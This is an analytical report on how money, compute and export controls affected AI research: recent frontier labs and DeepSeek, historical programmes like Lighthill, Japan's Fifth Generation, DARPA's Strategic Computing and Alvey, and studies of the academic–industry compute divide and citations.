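Meta had plenty of chips in early 2025, but its Llama 4 models disappointed users that April. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab. It also hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and others, offering some of them very high pay. This spending mainly added staff, unlike xAI's, which mainly added computing power.

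Ten months later, in April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6. OpenAI had reached that level in December 2025, so Meta was about four months behind. According to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026), Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 in October on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra shared first place that month, so Meta's rank depends a lot on the choice of tests.

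This looks like good value for a company of Meta's size, but the new staff may not deserve all the credit. Meta's computing capacity was also growing, and because its previous release had been unusually bad, the next model would probably have been better even with the old team.

The public may have gained less than Meta did. Anyone could download the Llama models and build on them, but Chen reports that both Muse Wonder models are proprietary.

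### Billions for companies without a product

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. In 2025 the company raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, with no revenue or product, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). It published no research in its first two years. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion and there were rumours of a first model, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

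Safe Superintelligence's silence is partly deliberate, since it planned from the start to avoid frequent releases. Sutskever argues that AI is returning to an "age of research", in which adding compute alone will no longer bring fundamental advances. Its investors are therefore funding a different direction of research, and benchmark scores may be the wrong way to judge it so far. Even so, in July 2026 the company made a deal for access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computing systems, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

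Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that July. The company released its first general-purpose model, Inkling, a year later. It meant the model as a base for customers to adapt, and acknowledges in *Inkling* (2026) that it isn't the strongest available. According to 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, Inkling performed worse than some Chinese models and borrowed from others. Its design drew on DeepSeek-V3, and its later training used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

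Training Inkling can't have used much of the $2 billion. The model uses 41 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations for each of those parameters per token, or 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. With chips at $2 an hour and the efficiency DeepSeek reported for its own training, the run would have cost around $20 million. Thinking Machines also had to pay for experiments, staff and other products, but a lack of money alone probably didn't stop it from training a larger model.

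Anthropic as a whole spent $2 billion on compute about every 18 days in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Safe Superintelligence's $7 billion would have lasted about nine weeks.

Inkling doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Thinking Machines was negotiating a round of at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) later put the planned amount at $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. The company's valuation would more than triple even though it has never had a leading model. Investors apparently back people as well as results.

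### Export controls and DeepSeek

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's processing power but slower links between chips. The United States banned the H800 too in October 2023. DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, already had about 10,000 A100s and was not short of cash. DeepSeek is therefore a rare case of a company that lost access to compute without losing funding.

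There is good evidence that the shortage made DeepSeek more efficient. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 had used 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which would cost about $5.6 million to rent. The model activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained much of it with low-precision arithmetic. Its engineers also wrote code to manage the traffic between chips. That code is the strongest sign that scarcity changed the research, because it compensated for the slower connections between chips that Nvidia had introduced to comply with the ban. The other methods would have saved any lab money, and DeepSeek might have adopted them without the shortage.

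DeepSeek's later models also performed well with little compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.6 in December 2025, almost as high as Grok 4 had five months earlier, with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. But the comparison with Grok 4 makes DeepSeek look especially efficient, and DeepSeek had five more months to learn from other labs.

A fairer comparison is between models trained with similar amounts of compute and released around the same time. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Alibaba each released a model that anyone could download, trained with just under 5 × 10^24 operations. Alibaba's scored 145.0 and OpenAI's 140.6. This fits the idea that Chinese labs get more from each chip, but the confidence intervals overlap and OpenAI's model wasn't its best. Some labs also tune their models more heavily to benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reports some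 evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than others.

The case that the ban held DeepSeek back is at least as strong. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7, slightly below GPT-5's score eight and a half months earlier. It was trained with about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. By the seven-point rule, matching GPT-5's compute would add about 12 points to its score, bringing it to 162, level with OpenAI's best model that month. This crude calculation suggests that a shortage of chips could explain the whole gap.

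Both explanations can be true. A chip shortage gives researchers a reason to look for methods that save compute, but those methods may only partly make up for the missing chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so labs with plenty of chips could use them too, as Thinking Machines did.

The overall setback to China from the controls is harder to measure. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The controls were in force throughout that period, so there is no earlier gap for comparison. Enforcement was also imperfect. Trade data suggest that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

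The controls don't explain everything about DeepSeek either. Moonshot faced the same rules, and four days before DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out, it released a model that scored 151.4. Alibaba reached 153.2 a month later. Ordinary users may also notice less of a difference than the index implies. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic in Stanford HAI's March ratings, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time.

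### How well money predicts rank

Among the largest American labs, money and compute predict rank poorly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ranked five of them for 2026 on several factors.

| Lab | Models | Compute | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| xAI | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the rankings for models and compute is −0.3, so the labs with more compute tended to have slightly worse models. The correlation between the rankings for models and talent is 0.8, but the talent ranking is a matter of judgement, and it's hard to judge a lab's researchers without being influenced by its models.

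The compute ranking is also disputed. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, and puts xAI fifth, not second. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, while DeepMind might have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. With Epoch AI's order, the correlation between models and compute rises to 0.1 if Meta was third and 0.5 if Anthropic was. With only five labs, chance could easily produce any of these correlations.

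Money matters more for joining the leading group than for rank within it. All five labs spend billions of dollars a year, and every company that has led the index since 2023 has had access to that kind of money. Companies with much less can still follow fairly closely. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them from Chinese labs with far less compute, have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI.

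xAI caught up about ten months after Colossus started running, and Meta about ten months after the Scale AI deal. Starting from nothing takes longer. xAI needed 28 months from its founding to reach Grok 4, and Anthropic needed about three years to reach Claude 3 Opus. Safe Superintelligence was 26 months old in August 2026, and Thinking Machines was 17 months old when it released Inkling, so it may be too early to call either a failure.

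The companies that struggled tended to lose important staff. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reports that a third of the Thinking Machines team has left, some of them for Meta. Daniel Gross, one of Safe Superintelligence's founders, also went to Meta. The Decoder reports high turnover at xAI and a culture of 12-hour days and seven-day weeks. But departures can't fully explain why these companies struggled, because OpenAI lost the founders of Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines and is still tied for the lead.

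OpenAI may have coped better because it had many more researchers and a product whose revenue paid for hiring more. The struggling companies had little income from AI and depended on investors. Their low revenue may be a result of poor research as much as a cause of it, because customers pay for good models.

Investors' choices distort all of these comparisons. They gave billions to Sutskever and Murati because both had already helped build leading models, so the results don't show what an ordinary team would do with the same money. Few of the companies disclose how much of this money they spent on research. The best-known cases are also mostly companies that survived. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build a chatbot, and Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff nine months later. Counting more companies like Inflection would probably make large investments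 look less effective.

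## Government AI programmes that grew or shrank suddenly

Governments often commission evaluations even of programmes that disappoint, whereas companies that fail rarely publish an account of what went wrong. Britain cut its AI research in 1973, and Japan, the United States and Britain all launched large programmes in 1982 and 1983. The American and British programmes were partly a response to Japan's, so their funding didn't simply follow success at home. However, none of these cases has a control group, and computers were getting faster everywhere, so some of the progress would have happened anyway.

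### Britain cuts AI research

In the early 1970s Edinburgh had one of the world's strongest AI groups. Its FREDDY II robot could assemble objects from a heap of parts, according to a University of Edinburgh history. The Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of British university science, had helped set up the department with a large grant in the 1960s. But according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the department's founders had fallen out, and the SRC worried that AI wasn't delivering what researchers had promised.

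The SRC asked James Lighthill, a mathematician best known for his work on fluids, for an outside opinion. In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of research on automation and on computer models of the nervous system, but saw little future for work that tried to connect the two, including robotics. The historian Jon Agar shows in *What is science for?* (2020) that the SRC had steered the supposedly independent inquiry from the start. The cut was therefore partly a result of disappointment with AI, so the loss of funding may not be the only reason the field was weak afterwards.

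Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, gives the bleakest account. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) points out that the Science Research Council's own computing committee recommended in June 1972 that machine intelligence get more support. The FREDDY project lost its funding in February 1973. Michie gives no figure for the wider cut, but describes a collapse that drove most of the trained researchers overseas, starting with the most gifted.

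Michie had personally lost a great deal, and other evidence suggests a milder effect. National Museums Scotland dates the development of FREDDY II to 1973–76, so some work on the robot continued. Edinburgh also opened a Department of Artificial Intelligence in 1974, according to Williams (2024). Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the report had helped AI there to flourish. But the same year, a review co-written by Roger Needham, who had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

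Britain's AI research output almost certainly fell. Michie's department alone had listed nearly 80 papers, books and theses for 1968–73. By the time Japan launched its programme, Britain had very few AI scientists and probably only one university department capable of such research, according to *Contemporary Cybernetics*, which summarises a later evaluation. However, logic programming, an Edinburgh speciality, did spread abroad. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them.

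### Japan bets on logic programming

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry based its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, on logic programming. The ministry wanted computers that could use many processors at once to reason over large stores of knowledge. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, was to build a prototype by the project's end, according to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*.

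Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project cost ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and employed about 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The encyclopedia article *Fifth Generation Computer* gives a slightly higher cost in yen but only $320 million, because it uses a different exchange rate. The project was a large funding shock for logic programming but a small one for Japanese industry, since its average annual cost was less than 1% of what electronics and communications companies spent on research.

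Technical output clearly rose. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the project for achieving enormous gains from parallel computing and for showing that logic could guide the design of both machines and software. The project would have been "a total failure" if judged by its economic impact, which was probably close to zero. Bibel, who worked on automated reasoning, thought this was the wrong test for basic research and expected large benefits later, but they didn't come. The research lost momentum once the project ended, and ICOT's specialised machines never found a substantial market.

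ICOT's engineers probably had a more lasting effect than its machines. Many were on loan from companies and went back to them. Brian Oakley, who ran Britain's rival programme, thought they would carry the results into Japanese industry. Ostler, who had worked at Fujitsu's laboratories in Tokyo, doubted this in *The Alvey Programme* (1990) because junior engineers had little say in what their employers developed.

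### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA, the American military's research agency, spent an extra $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a plan with two incompatible aims. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, wanted to improve chips, computers and AI software and see what became possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted products with deadlines, which would be easier to justify to Congress. Cooper chose a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for planning battles.

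The programme never got money as fast as its founders had planned.

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Money available or spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

Much of the 1985 shortfall came from moving some chip research to the missile defence programme. In 1986 Congress cut military research, and a new law forced automatic cuts to reduce the deficit. These cuts had little to do with how well AI was doing, which makes them closer to a natural experiment than most funding changes. But managers still chose which work to cut. In the programme for parallel computers, the budget for prototype machines fell by less than 4%, while the budget for everything else, including software tools, fell by 86%. Some teams building applications never got the parallel machines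 they expected.

Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's main computing office in 1987, thought AI was short of new ideas. Under him, the office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Slow progress after that cut could have resulted from the loss of money or from the shortage of ideas that Schwartz had seen.

While the money lasted, some of the research improved quickly. In January 1986, Carnegie Mellon University's system recognised 250 words of continuous speech. By 1987, the university's system recognised 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, although it took ten times as long as the speaker did. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, helped the US Navy track which ships were ready for duty. It did in 90 minutes what had taken staff 15 hours. But DARPA never got the general-purpose expert systems it wanted,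 and computer vision wasn't good enough for the driverless vehicle.

When Roland and Shiman published their history, nearly ten years after the programme ended, speech technology had reached commercial products and Carnegie Mellon was still using its experimental self-driving vehicles. They repeat a claim that a logistics program called DART was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI, but they give no accounts to support it.

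By the autumn of 1988, DARPA estimated that it had helped 120 people earn master's degrees and 100 earn doctorates in computer science. Some research groups coped well when the money stopped. Speech researchers at MIT, for example, found commercial partners. But Thinking Machines, which made the programme's best-known parallel computer, failed as a hardware manufacturer and turned to software. Some people blamed the failure on DARPA's support, which they said had shielded the company from the market for too long.

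### Britain tries again

Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey programme, which planned to spend £350 million over five years from 1983. About £200 million would come from the government and the rest from companies, which had to pay half the cost of their own projects. The government told Parliament that its share would not add to departments' existing allocations (Hansard, 1983). The programme was a funding shock for AI researchers, but other work probably lost money to pay for it.

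AI was one of four areas in Britain's Alvey Programme, alongside software engineering, chips and the ways people interact with computers. The programme's organisers called it "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to avoid reminding people of the 1973 Lighthill report, which had criticised AI research.

The Alvey programme rebuilt much of what Britain had lost. In *To every thing there is a season*, Georghiou (2018) recalls that the official evaluation he co-wrote found that Alvey had largely met its technical aims and created a large research community. Erik Arnold, who evaluated the AI part, also found that it had strengthened academic research. Stansell reports in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* that the programme won praise for attracting top scientists back to Britain.

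The Alvey programme did much less for industry. Leading participants such as GEC and Plessey kept losing ground to competitors. Oakley, the programme's director, concedes in *Look Back in Alvey* that it had produced few commercially successful products, and partly blames years of high interest rates for discouraging investment.

Georghiou sees some longer-term benefits from Alvey, though not all are convincing. One project helped the electronics company Racal develop its mobile phone service, Vodafone, but the service launched in 1985, only about two years after Alvey began, so the programme can't deserve much of the credit. Alvey's practice of funding companies and universities to work together is a clearer legacy. European research programmes copied it and were still using it in 2018.

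A government-appointed committee wanted $1.5 billion to extend Alvey's work, according to Stansell in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*. Instead, Ostler reports, public funding fell from £200 million over five years to less than £60 million over three, a drop of more than half in the annual amount. In Hansard (1988), an MP complains that the lack of a successor had left a void. The research community that Alvey had enlarged then had to compete for less money, as happened after the NIH doubling. Oakley said the AI strategy had always been a ten-year plan.

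### Why the programmes disappointed

Japan's commitment to logic programming was the most obvious bet on one approach, but Michie complains that Alvey's version of AI was also narrow, leaving little room for machine learning. Engineers usually built expert systems by interviewing specialists, and Michie argues that this often fails because skilled people can't explain what they do. A good typist, for example, can type the alphabet in seconds but needs several minutes to mark the letters on a diagram of the keyboard. A program that learns from examples of experts' decisions avoids this problem. Michie had a professional interest in such methods, but the later success of machine learning supports his argument.

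Strategic Computing spread its funding more widely, with 153 projects at 91 institutions by 1987. But its applications needed several technologies to succeed at once. For example, a driverless vehicle could not drive without working computer vision, however good its processors were.

Specialised hardware also became outdated quickly. DARPA spent more than $15 million on computers for its researchers between 1984 and 1992, much of it on machines designed to run LISP, then the favourite programming language in AI. The Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* reports that DARPA negotiated discounts of 35% to 45%. By 1986, however, most researchers wanted general-purpose workstations, which cost a third or a quarter of a LISP machine's list price. Even with the discount, DARPA had paid about twice as much as a workstation would soon cost. Buying early did let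 researchers start sooner, which may have been worth some of the extra money.

For the Alvey programme, Oakley chose an untested GEC computer for a bulk purchase because it was British, and later called the decision an expensive mistake. Georghiou reports that having to use British hardware delayed one project, whose researchers compared the British machine to a Trabant and its American rival to a Ferrari.

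Deadlines caused trouble because much of the necessary technology didn't exist yet. Roland and Shiman argue that managers can schedule a project like the Apollo spacecraft if its components are within reach, but can't schedule inventions. Schwartz said something similar about new ideas in AI: "you can't create it by a crash program". Still, Cooper may have been right that Congress wouldn't have paid for the research without promises of specific products.

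### Canada's small bet on neural networks

Geoffrey Hinton earned a doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, studying neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. He struggled to find funding in Britain and moved to the United States, then to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR's first AI programme ended in the mid-1990s. In 2004 CIFAR backed a new one, led by Hinton, which brought neural network researchers together on a budget of a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

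In 2012 Hinton and two students trained AlexNet, a neural network that won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. Technology companies soon began investing heavily in the method. This single case is weak evidence that small, patient grants work better than billion-dollar programmes.

Survivorship bias distorts that comparison. People remember that CIFAR funded neural networks because neural networks succeeded, but its first programme also funded researchers in logic-based AI, whose work had much less influence on today's systems. Larger funders also supported neural networks. Schwartz started a DARPA programme on them while cutting funding for expert systems, and Japan followed the Fifth Generation with a neural network project on a similar budget. The Japanese project had far less influence than AlexNet, so heavy spending on the right subject did not guarantee a comparable result.

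Strategic Computing's $1 billion would have paid for 80 programmes costing $500,000 a year for 25 years. A fair comparison of the two approaches would depend on how many of those 80 would have produced something important. Canada's success is one example, and people picked it out after seeing the result.

Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* contrasts Strategic Computing with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no financial support. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the web ran on the internet, which grew out of earlier networks that DARPA had funded.

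AlexNet also depended on money from elsewhere. Hinton's students trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, using a huge collection of labelled photographs that other researchers had assembled. More funding for neural networks in 1987 couldn't have bought either. Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, suggests that many of Strategic Computing's goals were also premature. Canada's funding helped keep a few researchers working on an unfashionable idea until computers were fast enough to test it properly, and the amount was so small that nobody had to promise a product by a fixed date.

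## Which institutions and research subjects gain

AlexNet's victory in the 2012 image recognition contest showed how well graphics chips suited neural networks, and by 2016 researchers commonly used 10 to 100 of them for a single model. Computing power had suddenly become more valuable in AI research, and some organisations could afford far more of it than others.

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) uses this surprise as a natural experiment. The episode shows who gains when money can suddenly buy faster progress, although it wasn't strictly a funding shock, because nobody's budget changed overnight.

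### Who published more after 2012

Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten cover AI, and the other 47 cover subjects that deep learning affected much less, such as software engineering and mobile computing. They used the years before 2012 to work out how each AI conference had moved with trends shared by the other 47. They then projected those trends forward and compared the projection with what happened.

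| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year | Same, with each paper divided among its authors |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +47 | +26 |
| 46 of the largest technology companies | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4 (not significant) | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 0 (not significant) | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
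| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

In the first column, a paper by a Stanford professor and a Google researcher counts once for each group. Dividing credit for each paper among its authors removes this double counting, and every group of universities outside the top 50 then loses share.

A lower-ranked university could have published more every year and still be among those that Ahmed and Wahed say were crowded out by companies and elite universities. AI conferences grew enormously in these years, and the model holds the total number of papers constant, so it measures whether a group had more or fewer papers than it normally would at a conference of that size. Ahmed and Wahed put the loss for universities ranked 301–500 at 25% by dividing it by that group's average across all 57 conferences. AI conferences are larger than most of the others, so the true percentage is probably much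 smaller.

Several checks support the basic pattern. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they applied the method to software engineering conferences, or when they treated the contest as if it had taken place in 2009. University rankings from 2011 gave nearly the same results as rankings from 2018, so success in AI doesn't explain why the universities that gained were ranked at the top. There is no such check for companies, and some may be on the 2018 list of the world's largest firms partly because AI helped them grow.

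It is harder to show that computing power was the reason. After 2012 companies also had the advantage of large private datasets and high salaries, and they hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. AI had become commercially useful, which gave companies a new motive to publish. Still, the timing suggests that computing power mattered. The large technology companies gained little until 2014, while few researchers trained models on graphics chips, but by 2019 they were publishing about 180 extra papers per conference.

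The wording of the papers is also consistent with this. At one large AI conference, lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and the cost of computing, while companies wrote more about deep learning. Ahmed and Wahed also relate each group's output to the compute used to train each year's record-breaking models, but that measure has the same value for every group in a given year, so anything else that grew quickly after 2012 would have given a similar result.

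Universities could share in the companies' gains by working with them. Companies added only eight papers per conference per year on their own, but 41 with university co-authors. They favoured the top 50 universities, adding 26 joint papers with them and four with universities ranked 301–500.

Historically black universities in the United States showed no detectable change, perhaps because they had published little before. Between 2000 and 2019, Microsoft published more papers at the leading AI conferences than the country's historically black and Hispanic-serving institutions combined.

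### Universities keep the papers but lose the large models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the quarter of about 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone built 81% of them.

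Among all notable models, not just the largest, companies produced nearly 90% in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The United Nations University (UNU) puts the companies' share for 2025 at over 90%.

In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected papers from the AI section of the preprint repository arXiv. The number rose from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. About a third of the papers didn't make clear where their authors worked, so Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand for each year.

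If those samples are representative, academic teams wrote about 64% of the papers in both 2021 and 2025. Companies working alone wrote about 9% in both years, and mixed teams wrote the rest. These shares could be off by about five percentage points because the samples are small, but the large investments that followed ChatGPT didn't drive universities out of publishing.

Maganur and Kejriwal also find much less collaboration between universities and companies than if authors chose their partners at random. Random choice is a demanding standard, since colleagues in any field tend to write with each other. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the number and share of joint papers at leading conferences have grown since 2017 or 2018.

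The kind of work that universities can do has changed. At the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI, teams with a company author reported using hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. Besiroglu and colleagues also compared research topics between 2012 and 2021. When words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more common in a topic's abstracts, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.7%, and by 2.8% in language modelling.

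Many academics now study models that companies have built and released. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that anyone could download, and in 2021 65 NeurIPS papers, about 3% of the total, studied it or experimented on it. Companies' spending can therefore help universities if the companies share the results. In a small sample of 94 papers, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that all-academic teams released their code 81% of the time and all-company teams 49% of the time.

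Companies also support academic research directly, though less than governments do. The share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledge industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). These figures leave out companies' most important contributions, the salaries of their own researchers and the chips they use.

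Public computing programmes are meant to narrow the gap. The NAIRR pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 US states in its first two and a half years. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* asks whether researchers at poorer institutions will know how to use its permanent successor. If they don't, the universities that already have the most computing expertise may gain most from the public programme too.

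A country can gain influence in AI research even when its access to chips is restricted. UNU reports that China accounted for 33 of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, despite American restrictions on chip sales. The increase might have been larger without the restrictions.

### Whether more compute brings more citations

Papers from companies tend to attract more attention. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites an earlier study in which company teams were more likely to write highly cited papers and to propose leading models. Compute could be the reason, but so could talent, reputation or publicity.

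In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of compute. They extracted the graphics processors reported in 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. They estimated each paper's computing power by multiplying the number of processors by their theoretical top speed, but only 39% of the papers gave enough detail for this.

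Chen and colleagues ranked papers from 2020 to 2023 by computing power. Each year, the top fifth accounted for 84% to 90% of all the reported computing power but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. This gap is not strong evidence that compute hardly matters, because a group chosen for its computing power was bound to have a larger share of that than of anything else.

For example, suppose four papers use one chip each, a fifth uses 16, and citations depend only on compute, with an elasticity of 0.25. The fifth paper then gets twice as many citations as each of the others, so it has 80% of the chips and 33% of the citations. Steeply diminishing returns would produce almost the same gap that Chen and colleagues found, even if only compute affected citations.

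Their regressions are more informative because they compare papers on the same topic from the same year and conference, and adjust for team size and the number of organisations involved. A tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8), enough to move a typical paper from the middle of the ranking to just above it. Computing power explains less than 0.5% of the variation in rankings, and the association is too small to distinguish from zero when citations are ranked across fields in a different way.

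Citation counts respond more strongly to compute than the ranking does. In one model, ten times the compute is associated with 61% more citations on average, an elasticity of about 0.2. A second model, which gives less weight to a few extremely popular papers, implies an elasticity of about 0.07. The estimates may differ because compute adds few citations to most papers but helps a few become very widely cited.

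None of these estimates shows cause and effect. Well-known teams may get both more chips and more citations, though adjusting for the authors' earlier citations and similar factors reduced the main estimate only slightly. The study could also understate the benefit of compute, because it includes only papers that the conferences accepted. If large experiments impress reviewers, a paper with little compute needs a better idea to get in, so compute will look less useful among accepted papers than it is. More supercomputer time from XSEDE didn't detectably raise citations per paper.

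*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Citations correlated only modestly with the number of processors and more strongly with total computing speed. The median accepted paper used four processors.

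The introduction to their paper also links more processors to higher acceptance rates at eight conferences. Only ICLR publishes the papers it rejects, so the data can't support the claim for the other seven. Rejected ICLR papers used somewhat less compute on average, but the distributions of compute use for accepted and rejected papers were very similar.

### What published papers leave out

These results are weak evidence about frontier labs, mainly because the labs run much bigger experiments. In 2025, the median paper in Chen and colleagues' sample had about as much computing power as four Nvidia A100 processors, which were introduced in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had over a million times as much at the end of that year. A relationship found among papers with four or eight processors might not hold at that scale, particularly if some methods only work in large models.

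Papers also often understate the compute behind them. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 lead authors about 312 papers, and for 140 of these they could compare the authors' answers with the published number of processors. Authors had used more processors than the paper reported in 46% of the 140 papers and fewer in 15%. Some of the additional processors ran experiments that the final version left out. At a frontier lab, where experiments take most of the research compute, the omission is probably much larger.

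Researchers who use a company's model over the internet may report no hardware. Chen and colleagues point out that such work still depends on a great deal of compute, which the company owns. Their study therefore misses some of the ways compute helps academics.

The most important omission from paper counts is the research that companies keep secret. A lab that discovers a cheaper way to train models can earn far more by using it than by publishing it. According to UNU, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the training code, model size, data size or training time of several of their largest systems. Fudan University reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40. If labs publish less as they spend more, paper counts could make their research appear to be slowing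 down when it is speeding up.

Citations can miss some of the value of even a fully published result. A method that halves the cost of training might be cited as often as a clever method that nobody uses, but the lab would recover the cost of developing the first method in its next training run.

### Whether AI research became narrower

The institutions that gained after 2012 study different subjects from those that declined, so a change in who does the research can also change what it covers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this on arXiv papers posted up to August 2020. They used a program to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics and measured how varied the topics were.

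One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, depends on both the size of the topics and how different they are:

diversity = the sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of topics.

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on two topics, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. With two topics at a distance of 1, an even split gives a diversity of 0.25. If one topic grows to 90% of the research, diversity falls to 0.09.

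The diversity of AI research topics rose strongly after 2012, then stopped rising in 2017. A measure that ignores the size of topics levelled off earlier. The first years of the deep learning boom therefore made AI research broader, probably because the new methods opened up work on images, speech and text. Diversity fell after 2017 in some versions of the analysis, but the results as a whole don't show a clear narrowing.

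Research involving companies covered a narrower range of subjects than other research. Companies concentrated on subjects such as recommendation systems, advertising and making graphics chips run faster, while universities did more on medical scans, health care and the law. Klinger and colleagues found weaker evidence of a difference when they compared individual organisations of similar output, with a statistically significant result in only five of 18 regressions. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the organisations with the narrowest research, as were Google and Microsoft.

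Individual organisations generally came to study a slightly wider range of topics over time, but the field as a whole did not. Klinger and colleagues suggest this could be because organisations were all adding the same new topics, or because those with a narrower range were growing fastest. Ahmed and Wahed's finding that large technology companies and elite universities gained the most fits the second explanation.

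### The rise of language models

Klinger's data stop more than two years before ChatGPT's release. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers the years since, using keywords to identify topics in 80,814 papers from five major conferences between 2017 and 2025.

| Subject | Papers in an earlier year | Papers in 2025 | Change in share of all papers |
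|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Under 340 (2022) | 3,720 | Under 4% to 19% |
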